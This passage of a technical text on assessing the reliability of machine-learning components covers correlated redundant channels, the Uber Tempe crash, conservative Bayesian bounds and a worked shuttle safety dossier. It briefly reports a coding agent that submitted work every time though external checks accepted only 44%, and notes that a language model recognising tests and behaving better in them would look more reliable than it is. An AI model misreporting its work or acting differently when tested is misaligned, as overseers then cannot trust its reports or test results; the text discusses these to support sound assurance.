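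The tester should measure the intervals from the failure to its detection, from detection to the start of the response, and from the start of the response to a safe state. Their sum must be shorter than the time before harm occurs. In the drives where bit flips found by search were injected at a dangerous moment, a hazard such as leaving the lane occurred after 3.6 seconds on average, and a collision after 5.1 seconds. A fallback that needed ten seconds would be too slow there, however reliably it worked.

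Language-model products need recovery tests too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats recovery as something to measure and recommends stopping an agent at five points, from before it starts to after it finishes. The hardest point is just after the agent has changed an external system but before it has recorded the change. For example, if an agent crashes after sending a customer a refund but before recording it, its replacement must detect that refund to avoid sending another.

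A failed component must also be unable to reach the means of recovery. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and the data needed to restore it. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have removed that access. A product also cannot rely on the agent to report its own failures. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

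### Redundant channels that fail together

A second channel can provide high coverage if it fails independently of the first, but that independence is difficult to establish. Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million.

In the classic 1986 test, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases.

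Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Correlated failures can eliminate a backup's coverage. Program 8 failed 323 times in the million cases, and program 20 failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, program 20 would have corrected 99.9% of program 8's failures as a backup. But it failed on all 323 of those cases, so its coverage would have been zero. As a backup for program 3, it would have corrected about 86% of the failures.

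The shared faults came from the difficult parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when the computer keeps only a few digits. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, although they had worked separately.

Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they drew limited conclusions from one small program and said that several versions can still be more reliable than one, though perhaps less so than independence predicts. An engineer therefore needs evidence about joint failures before multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. However,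 in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rates are extremely low.

The question has become practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. Versions from one model may share its misunderstandings, and different models may be too similar to prevent this, as their shared mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest.

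Redundant classifiers can also agree on an input that none of them has learned to recognise. At a workshop of the International Federation for Information Processing, IFIP (2024), researchers compared eight designs that let classifiers reject an input instead of answering. Ideally, each design would reject every input of an unknown kind. A simple vote among classifiers rejected 90% of unknown inputs in a test with facial expressions, but 37% with flowers and 25% with food. The best design for images rejected 100%, 87% and 89% in the same three tests.

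Engineers can measure a second channel's coverage directly by collecting the demands on which the first channel fails and counting how often the second is right. The second channel's average accuracy on all demands cannot replace this measurement, as program 20 shows.

### Whether safeguards can close the gap

Engineers disagree about how far these safeguards can support a safety claim. In *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance*, Ledinot, Quere and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning cannot do better than roughly one error in 1,000 inferences, several orders of magnitude short of what critical systems need. They conclude that fault-tolerant architecture, careful development of the model, and conventional assurance of software and hardware could not together make up the difference. They propose specifying and verifying behaviour over whole volumes of the input space instead of at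 separate points, with a minimum goal of no more than one error in 100,000 inferences.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that requiring a learned component to be safe restricts what it can do and is often unnecessary. A conventional safety function can shut down a reactor or set railway signals to "stop" without any information about the component. If the component performs badly, the safety function intervenes too often, which makes the product less reliable but not unsafe.

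Some arithmetic helps to separate the two positions. The table assumes a component that fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Permitted product failures | Coverage needed | Natural failures to handle without a miss, for 95% confidence | Demands needed to produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 3 million | 3 billion |

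The last column is the number of demands testers would need if they ignored the safeguards and tested the whole product directly. Measuring coverage on natural failures is therefore still subject to the limits of statistical testing, but it can reduce the work, because testers can run the component alone on all the demands and then test the whole product only on the demands where the component failed. Such tests can cover a gap of two orders of magnitude, but not six.

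The larger gap can close only if engineers have some other reason to trust the safeguard. A simple, conventional one may be open to proof or exhaustive checking, and Littlewood and Rushby showed how belief that one channel is fault-free can combine with the failure rate of another. This is the strongest case for Winther and Fredriksen's approach. They require evidence for three claims when a monitor hands control from a learned component to an older controller:

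1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over before the product becomes unsafe.
2. The older controller can then keep the product safe.
3. Neither the learned component nor the monitor can stop the older controller from working.

These claims are realistic where simple sensors can detect the danger and a safe state is easy to reach. Radar can detect that a car is about to hit something, but not whether a stopped bus has its red lights flashing, so a safeguard against passing a stopped school bus would need perception much like the component's own. An aircraft in flight also can't reach a safe state by simply stopping. In such cases, Ledinot and colleagues are right that the component itself has to improve.

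Their ceiling is less certain than their conclusion suggests. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance*, a 2023 forerunner, mentions a ceiling of around one error in 100, ten times worse than the 2024 figure. The ceiling also applies to single inferences. A product that combines several inferences, such as the airport sign detector, can fail much less often if their errors are not strongly correlated. The German Aerospace Center's collision-avoidance software has no such ceiling at the points in its table, because it stores a correction for every wrong answer.

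### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 shows that a product can have several possible safeguards, none of which works. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph.

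| Seconds before impact | What the perception system reported | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
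| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Burton and Herd's terms, this was an insufficiency of specification. The system reported no fault during the trip, so a fallback that waited for an error message could not have activated.

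The car's plan for emergencies relied on the operator, but the car gave the operator no alert when the one-second delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce its severity. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, with immediate effect, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph.

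The operator was watching a television show on a phone and had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its cars, and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed the distraction. A takeover test with an alert volunteer who expects a failure would have greatly overestimated this safeguard's coverage.

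Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have avoided fewer collisions in reality.

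The design met none of Winther and Fredriksen's three conditions. The car recognised the danger too late, its emergency response could not keep the pedestrian safe, and switching on the new system disabled the old one. A resilience test on a closed track could have exposed all three failures, with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk and an operator who did not expect the crossing. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but ordinary driving seldom tests what happens when perception fails.

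After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which removed one perception fault. Uber also allowed full braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, and put a second operator back in the car. These last three changes increase safeguard coverage and would help with perception faults nobody has found yet.

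## Combining the three kinds of evidence

An audit report, a proof and a count of test failures have no common unit, so an assessor has to translate them into probabilities before combining them. The method depends on whether the component has ever failed. If it has not, the assessor can start from a belief that it is fault-free and work out how much failure-free tests strengthen the reliability claim. Once it has failed, the assessor can no longer hold that belief and has to work with failure rates and safeguards instead.

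### Clean tests and a belief in fault-freeness

Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the method for a component that has not failed. The assessor first uses audits and proofs to set $P$, the probability that the component is fault-free. If it is faulty, it has some unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), $q$. Suppose it passes $a$ independent tests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it also survives the next $b$ demands is

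$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{a+b}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{a}}$$

The denominator is the chance of passing the tests, and the numerator is the chance of both passing the tests and surviving the later demands.

The value of $q$ is hard to estimate, even for an expert. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true pfd. The assessor therefore uses whichever value of $q$ makes $R$ smallest. This is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

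The worst $q$ is low enough that the component has a fair chance of passing the tests, but high enough that it could then fail in use. A component that fails on half of all demands would almost certainly have failed a test, and one that fails once in a trillion demands will probably never fail in use.

The calculation is short when the future demands are as many as the tests. Let both numbers be $n$ and let $x = (1-q)^n$, the chance that a faulty component passes the tests. Then

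$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)x^2}{P + (1-P)x}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-P)x^2 + 2Px - P = 0$, whose positive solution is $x = \sqrt{P}/(1+\sqrt{P})$. At that point $R$ equals $2x$, so the worst-case chance of surviving as many demands again is

$$R_{\min} = \frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and 10,000 clean tests, the worst $q$ is about 0.00009. A component with that pfd has a 41% chance of passing all the tests. The table gives the worst-case chance of survival for three values of $P$ and three lengths of future use.

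| Belief in fault-freeness before testing | Future use a tenth as long as the tests | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

As the future use gets longer, each figure falls towards $P$, the lower bound for any number of demands. Even a 10% belief in fault-freeness is useful if the tests greatly outnumber future demands, as they can for a reactor protection system. For a car model, the tests could be the fleet's first year on the road. If the assessor's initial belief in fault-freeness was 50% and the fleet had no failures that year, a fleet of the same size has at least an 83% chance of getting through the next year without one.

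An assessor might prefer to spread the belief about $q$ over many values instead of choosing one. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this never gives a lower result than the worst single value. Clean tests shift a spread-out belief towards smaller values of $q$, which makes the forecast more favourable, but they cannot shift a belief concentrated on one value.

The choice of spread can greatly change the result. Suppose the assessor has a 10% belief in fault-freeness and treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the component is faulty. Nearly all faulty components would then fail within a few tests, so clean tests quickly favour fault-freeness, even though an average pfd of one half looks pessimistic. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor would calculate a chance of more than 99.9% that the next 10,000 demands will also go well. With the same 10% belief, the worst-case spread gives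 48%. The difference comes entirely from the assumed spread, which no evidence supported.

The worst case also depends on the question. In the example with $P = 0.5$, the $q$ that minimises survival gives the assessor a 71% belief in fault-freeness after the tests. It would be wrong to quote 71% elsewhere as a cautious figure, because a faulty component with a tiny pfd would pass the tests as easily as a fault-free one. The cautious figure for belief in fault-freeness is still the original 50%.

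### What a single failure does

A single failure shows that the component is not fault-free, so $P$ drops to zero. The worst-case chance of future survival also drops to zero, because the assessor had stated no belief about how often a faulty component would fail. The calculation therefore allows a pfd close to 1, even if the component succeeded a million times before and after the failure.

Strigini and Povyakalo think this fragility is realistic. When a product considered practically immune to design faults fails, its operators usually withdraw it and repair the fault. Otherwise they have to show that the failure had another cause, or that the fault is rare enough to accept. In each case, they abandon the original argument. For most perception networks, a failure ends the argument early in testing, so the formula for $R_{\min}$ is mainly useful for simple safeguards and narrow claims, such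 as those about a single kind of dangerous failure.

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper on collections of inference problems shows what an assessor would have to believe in advance for the claim to remain supported after a failure. Of all the probability distributions for the pfd that agree with the assessor's stated beliefs, their method finds the one that gives the worst forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo's scheme is the special case in which the assessor states only $P$. In the general method, the assessor can also state the probability that the pfd lies in each of several ranges.

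In one example, the assessor has a 90% belief in fault-freeness, a 9% belief that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is above zero but at most one in a million, and about a 0.9% belief that it is between one in a million and one in 100,000. A failure eliminates the first belief. In the worst case it also eliminates the second, because the pfd in that range could be so close to zero that a failure would be practically impossible. Only the remaining 1% or so counts. If many successes follow, the guaranteed chance of surviving another 10,000 demands rises towards 90.5% but can't exceed it. If the upper limit of the third range is one in 1,000 instead, the guarantee can never exceed 0.0045%. An assessor who expects failures therefore needs prior evidence that the component will be very reliable even if it is faulty.

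More cautious assumptions also require more testing. Suppose the assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. An assessor who starts with every pfd equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. An assessor who keeps only a few of the probabilities implied by that starting point, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

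### Quasi-fault-freeness and deep networks

Another drawback of starting from fault-freeness is that clean tests can't distinguish it from a very small pfd. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that in the worst case even an infinite number of clean tests does not increase an assessor's belief in perfection. They start instead from quasi-fault-freeness, where a pfd below a stated limit $\varepsilon$ counts as practically zero.

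The limit depends on the product. For a reactor protection system that will face 100 demands, a failure probability of 0.0001 per demand is small enough, because it gives a 99% chance of handling them all.

If $P$ is the belief that the pfd is at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case result for equal numbers of tests and future demands becomes

$$R_{\min} = (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

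provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough for $n$ demands that the worst faulty component has a larger pfd. With a 90% belief that the pfd is at most one in a million, 10,000 clean tests guarantee a 96% chance of 10,000 more successes, compared with 97% for true fault-freeness. For a million tests and a million further demands, the guarantee is only 36%.

This weaker starting point suits learned components better. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use it to extend the method to networks that no longer learn after deployment. To the errors that come with training, they add the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task. It is above zero if the right answers are uncertain, for example because two people label the same image differently. Training can't remove this error, so Zhao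 and colleagues treat careful development as an attempt to eliminate the others. An assessor could then have some confidence that the pfd has reached the Bayes error, rather than zero.

A proof can also supply the starting belief. Suppose engineers have proved a network robust in regions around many sample inputs, and 99.9% of the inputs in actual use fall within those regions. If the network is right throughout the regions, its pfd is at most 0.001. However, the verifier might have a bug, some inputs in a region might need a different answer from the sample at its centre, or the network might be wrong about the sample itself. If the assessor gives these possibilities a total probability of 10%, the starting belief is 90% that the pfd is at most 0.001, and operation without failures can then strengthen it.

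Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input. For networks with a few inputs, such as collision-avoidance networks, proofs can cover a large share of actual use. For images, regions around samples cover so little of actual use that the bound would be close to 1 and the proof would add almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to turn most development activities into a number. They expect assessors to need expert judgement and records of networks that other teams developed in similar ways.

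### When clean tests lower confidence

All these formulas assume independent tests. Correlation between tests reduces the amount of evidence they provide. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also found that when tests may be correlated, a long run of clean tests can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence that the pfd meets its bound.

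The model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second probability is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first test, so a component with a pfd of 0.0002 would have a 99.98% chance of passing any number of tests.

A simplified example shows the effect. The required bound is 0.0001, and the assessor considers only three possibilities.

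| Possibility | Belief before testing | After 5,000 clean tests | After 100,000 | After 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pfd of 0.00001, independent tests | 70% | 93% | 84% | 9% |
| pfd of 0.001, independent tests | 25% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| pfd of 0.0002, every test has the same outcome | 5% | 7% | 16% | 91% |

Only the component in the first row meets the bound. The early tests help because they rule out the second possibility. But a component with a pfd of 0.00001 should fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests, so if no failure appears, the assessor begins to doubt that the tests are sound.

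Tests may miss a component's faults for ordinary reasons. The program that generates the tests may never produce a difficult demand, or a defective oracle may overlook every failure. A language model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would also appear more reliable than it is. The assessor can look for these problems directly, for example by running an earlier version with known faults through the same tests and checking that it fails.

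The decline does not happen if the component might be fault-free. If the first row of the table described a fault-free component, that component could produce any number of successes, and confidence would level off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao derive this limit in their follow-up paper, using the example of a reactor protection system. Confidence stays below certainty because we can't use further successes to tell a fault-free component from a defective set of tests.

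The same paper also shows that a few failures early in testing can allow confidence to grow higher than a clean record would. A mix of successes and failures rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that every outcome is a copy of the first. Many successes must still follow, and each additional failure greatly increases the number required. If the assessor started with too strong a suspicion of correlation, no number of successes is enough.

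### A backup that might be fault-free

The calculations so far have concerned one component. For a product with a backup, Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying them is valid.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for a credible claim of perfection. The secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired. Either can shut down the reactor alone. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the probability that B is not fault-free. If B is fault-free, the whole system can't fail. If B has a fault, Littlewood and Rushby assume the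 worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Therefore

$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le P(\text{A fails and B has a fault}) = p_A \times p_B$$

We can multiply $p_A$ and $p_B$ because A's failure depends on which demand arrives, while B either has a fault or does not before any demand arrives. Once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B has a fault. If $p_B$ were B's failure rate, we could not simply multiply the two, because B is more likely to fail on a demand where A fails.

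The result holds only if each channel can make the product safe without the other, and the channels should share as little equipment as possible. "Fault-free" must mean that B always meets the real safety need, since a perfect implementation of a wrong specification would not help. The formula covers only failures to act, so needless interventions again need a separate estimate.

In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for mistakes common to both channels and assume that such a mistake always causes failure. The bound becomes

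$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product of $p_A$ and $p_B$ to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because $C$ would be unchanged. British assessors often impose a similar "claim limit", accepting no probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system.

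*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of $p_B$. It can be the share of faulty programs among all those the same process might produce, or an assessor's doubt about one particular program. A process audit is evidence about the first, while a proof about the delivered program is evidence about the second.

The bound supports the common design in which a simple conventional safeguard monitors a learned network. If the network fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 95% sure that the safeguard is fault-free, the product's probability of failure is at most 0.00005, apart from $C$. This figure averages over a 95% chance that the safeguard stops every failure and a 5% chance that it might stop none, in which case the product fails once in 1,000 demands. An operator with a large fleet would quickly find out which was true.

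Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the bound to a backup that is only quasi-fault-free. If $p_B$ is now the probability that the backup's pfd exceeds $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A p_B$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound in the example rises only from 0.00005 to 0.000051.

An assessor may have only an upper limit and a level of confidence for each factor. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) provides a simple rule for this case, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is. The doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. The rule holds whether or not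 the two doubts are independent, because the product can exceed its limit only if at least one factor exceeds its own.

### Assurance cases and shared assumptions

How well the numbers support a claim about the product depends on the argument that connects them to it. An *assurance case*, such as the safety case in AMLAS, sets out that argument in writing. It divides the claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly, and it states the assumptions behind each step. Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence.

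For a vehicle, the top claim might be that it fails in at most one of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. Representative tests would support a claim about the detector's failure rate, and resilience tests would support a claim about the safeguards. The audit would support easily overlooked claims, such as that the test data were separate from the training data, that the labels were right, and that the tested version is the one in the vehicle. The failure rate calculation applies only if all of these claims are true, but a good audit does not lower the calculated rate.

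Counting the same evidence twice is a common danger. Suppose an assessor reads a file that includes the results of 10,000 clean tests, sets $P$ at 50%, and then uses those tests in the formula. If the initial belief of 50% already reflected them, the formula adds confidence that the evidence does not justify. Entering the same 10,000 tests twice in the formula itself would raise the worst-case chance of 10,000 more successes from 83% to 89%.

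Shared assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose a proof and a test campaign each support the same claim, and the assessor has a 10% doubt about each. If the doubts were independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong would be only 1%. But both may rely on the same written requirement. If there is a 5% chance that the requirement is wrong, and this accounts for half the doubt in each argument, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. A third argument relying on the same requirement could not bring it below 5%. The assessor should therefore list the assumptions that several arguments share, state the doubt about each one once, and look for direct evidence about it.

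Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which a shared assumption defeated a backup. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumps, and the aircraft used the one rated healthier. That computer was calculating correct commands but could not send them. A separate unit that monitored the fuel levels could generate a warning, but the warning computer discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the design treated a computer that could not send commands as healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

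### A worked dossier

In this hypothetical dossier, a company wants to show that an automated shuttle fails to respond safely in at most one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, a product pfd of at most 0.0001. The shuttle uses a learned detector to find pedestrians, and its safeguards are a plausibility check on the detector's output and a conventional braking system with its own radar.

The testers run the detector alone on 30,000 encounters drawn from the operational profile, and it misses 12 pedestrians. These misses show that the detector has faults, so $P$ is zero and the formula for tests without failures does not apply. The observed miss rate is 0.0004 per encounter, with a 95% upper bound of 0.00065.

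The testers then need to know how often the safeguards fail when the detector does. Twelve misses are too few to measure this, so the company searches its fleet recordings for natural misses and collects 600. It replays them through the complete product, and the safeguards fail on 30, or 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.8%. The company can't use these recordings to estimate the detector's failure rate, because it selected them for misses.

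The assessor multiplies the two bounds:

$$0.00065 \times 0.068 \approx 0.000044$$

The second figure already describes how the safeguards behave when the detector has failed, so multiplying the two figures does not assume that the detector and the safeguards fail independently. Each figure carries 5% doubt, and adding these doubts leaves 90% confidence in both figures together. The product appears to meet its target by a factor of more than two.

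Testing the complete product on the 30,000 encounters would have been simpler but riskier. If the safeguards fail on 5% of misses, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 misses would have got past them. A single product failure would have raised the upper bound at 90% confidence to 0.00013, above the target.

The process audit then shows that 6,000 of the 30,000 test encounters are also in the training data. The detector missed none of these, as expected, because it had learned from them. Removing them leaves 12 misses in 24,000 encounters, which raises the detector's upper bound to 0.00081 and the product figure to 0.000055. The claim still holds, but only because the assessor could identify the duplicates and repeat the calculation.

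The safeguard figure has a less visible weakness, which is that it depends on the mix of misses used to measure it. Suppose the safeguards fail in 1% of cases where the detector loses a pedestrian it was tracking, and in 21% of cases where it never detects the pedestrian. Lost tracks are easier to find because they leave a trace in the recordings, and they make up 80% of the 600 misses. That mix gives the measured failure rate of 5%. If lost tracks make up only 30% of the misses in service, the safeguards fail in 15% of them.

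| Stage | Limit for the detector | Limit for the safeguards | Product figure | Target of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.00065 | 6.8% | 0.000044 | Met |
| Duplicates removed | 0.00081 | 6.8% | 0.000055 | Met |
| Safeguards really fail on 15% of misses | 0.00081 | 15% | 0.00012 | Not met |

With the corrected detector figure, the claim fails if the safeguards' share of failures exceeds about 12%. The assessor should therefore ask how the company found the 600 misses before asking for more. Another 6,000 misses from the same search would narrow the statistical uncertainty around 5% but would not correct the error caused by the search method.

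Both figures also rely on the same labels and the same assumptions about where pedestrians cross. If the people who labelled the recordings overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, those misses are absent from both the 12 and the 600. An assessor with a 5% doubt about these shared assumptions subtracts it once from the joint confidence, which leaves 85%.

The company also cannot use Littlewood and Rushby's bound to support the claim, because the safeguards failed on 30 recorded misses and so are not fault-free either. The company would need to add a simpler backup or find a narrower class of encounters that the existing safeguards handle without exception.

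The shuttle may still meet its target even though the claim failed. With a detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000 and safeguards that fail on 15% of those misses, the best estimate of the product's pfd is 0.000075, but there is too little evidence to support the bound. If both rates stayed the same and the company knew the 15% exactly, it would need about 68,000 valid test encounters instead of 24,000 to bring the bound below 0.0001. Improving how the safeguards respond to pedestrians the detector never detects would probably be quicker, and would also make the shuttle safer.

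## Reassessing the claim after a change

The shuttle's makers will probably retrain the detector once they understand its misses, and the dossier will then describe a version no longer in the vehicle. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think this is too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Other standards accept evidence from before a change, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) notes in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they do not specify how much weight to give it.

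### What each kind of change affects

Zhao separates changes to a service's configuration, its use and its oracle, because each can invalidate a different part of the assessment. It helps to treat changes to the platform (the processor and software that run the model) as a fourth case.

| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: retraining, new weights, a new prompt or decision threshold | Proofs and test results for the old version; measured safeguard coverage | Requirements, operational profile, unused test data | Representative tests, proofs, replay of the new version's failures through the product |
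| Platform: new processor or software library | Proofs that depend on the exact arithmetic; timing and hardware-fault tests | Audit of data and training | Comparison of outputs on stored inputs; timing and hardware-fault tests |
| Use: new airport, new customers | The overall pfd and safeguard coverage | Proofs, for inputs inside the proved region; failure rates within each condition | The operational profile; tests in any new condition |
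| Oracle: new judge or labelling rules | Failure counts | Stored outputs; proofs of unchanged properties | Scoring of the stored outputs; checks of the judge's own errors |

A change to the component weakens the reliability claim more than any other kind of change. Salako and Muhammad count both further training and a new decision threshold as significant updates, and they restrict their results to the periods between such updates. Earlier estimates of safeguard coverage also stop being valid, because a new version fails in different ways. In the shuttle dossier, the safeguards missed 1% of lost tracks and 21% of pedestrians the detector never detected. Suppose 30% of the detector's misses are lost tracks and the rest are pedestrians it never detected. If retraining removed every lost track and changed nothing else, the detector would miss 30% fewer pedestrians, but the product would fail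 only 2% less often.

A change of use may not require new tests, because the assessor can reweight the old results to match the new operational profile. The airport sign detector would need new tests only for conditions, such as snow, that the old tests did not cover.

Suppose the oracle changes, and a billing assistant's new judge marks 3% of conversations as failures where the old one marked 2.4%. The operator can run the new judge on last month's stored conversations. If it marks 3% of those as failures too, the assistant has probably not become worse. If the operator replaces the model and the judge in the same week, this comparison is needed to separate the two effects.

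### Why retraining can break what worked

A trained model uses the same numbers for every input, so adjusting them to correct one response can alter others. A toy sign detector with two weights shows how. It reports a sign when

$$w_1 \times \text{contrast} + w_2 \times \text{brightness} > 0.5$$

where brightness is relative to an average scene and is negative in shade. The original weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.5$.

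| | Contrast | Brightness | Score with $w_2=-0.5$ | Score with $w_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign against the sun | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 (missed) | 0.6 (found) |
| Sign in shade | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.7 (found) | 0.4 (missed) |

Changing $w_2$ to zero lets the detector find the backlit sign but makes it miss the shaded one. With $w_1$ fixed at 1, no value of $w_2$ lets it find both, though setting $w_1$ to 1.5 and $w_2$ to −0.2 would. Training will optimise for finding both only if the data include shaded signs as well as backlit ones. A component retrained mainly on recent failures may therefore lose abilities that the new data do not cover.

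Large networks have far more freedom to satisfy both cases, but nobody can confirm that they do by inspecting the weights. Training again from scratch is also risky, since the 100 BERT models differed widely on unusual sentences even though their training differed only in random choices. Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. Salako and colleagues observe that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally reduce reliability. Waymo's school-bus failures began after a release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

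### When 99.9% agreement is too little

A developer may report that the new version gives the same answer as the old one on 99.9% of demands. If the target pfd is 0.0001, the remaining 0.1% is ten times the permitted failure rate. The new version could be much more reliable than the old one, equally reliable or much less reliable, depending on which version was right when they disagreed.

Let $q_+$ be the share of demands that only the new version handles correctly, and $q_-$ the share that only the old version does. Then

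$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} = \text{pfd}_{\text{old}} - q_+ + q_-$$

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same difference between gains and losses to judge new versions of AI agents, based on the tests whose outcome changed. Suppose 40 of 10,000 outcomes change, 30 for the better and 10 for the worse. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur only about 0.1% of the time, so the new version is probably better on average. It still has 10 new failures, and a safety assessor needs to know whether they are worse than the 30 it fixed.

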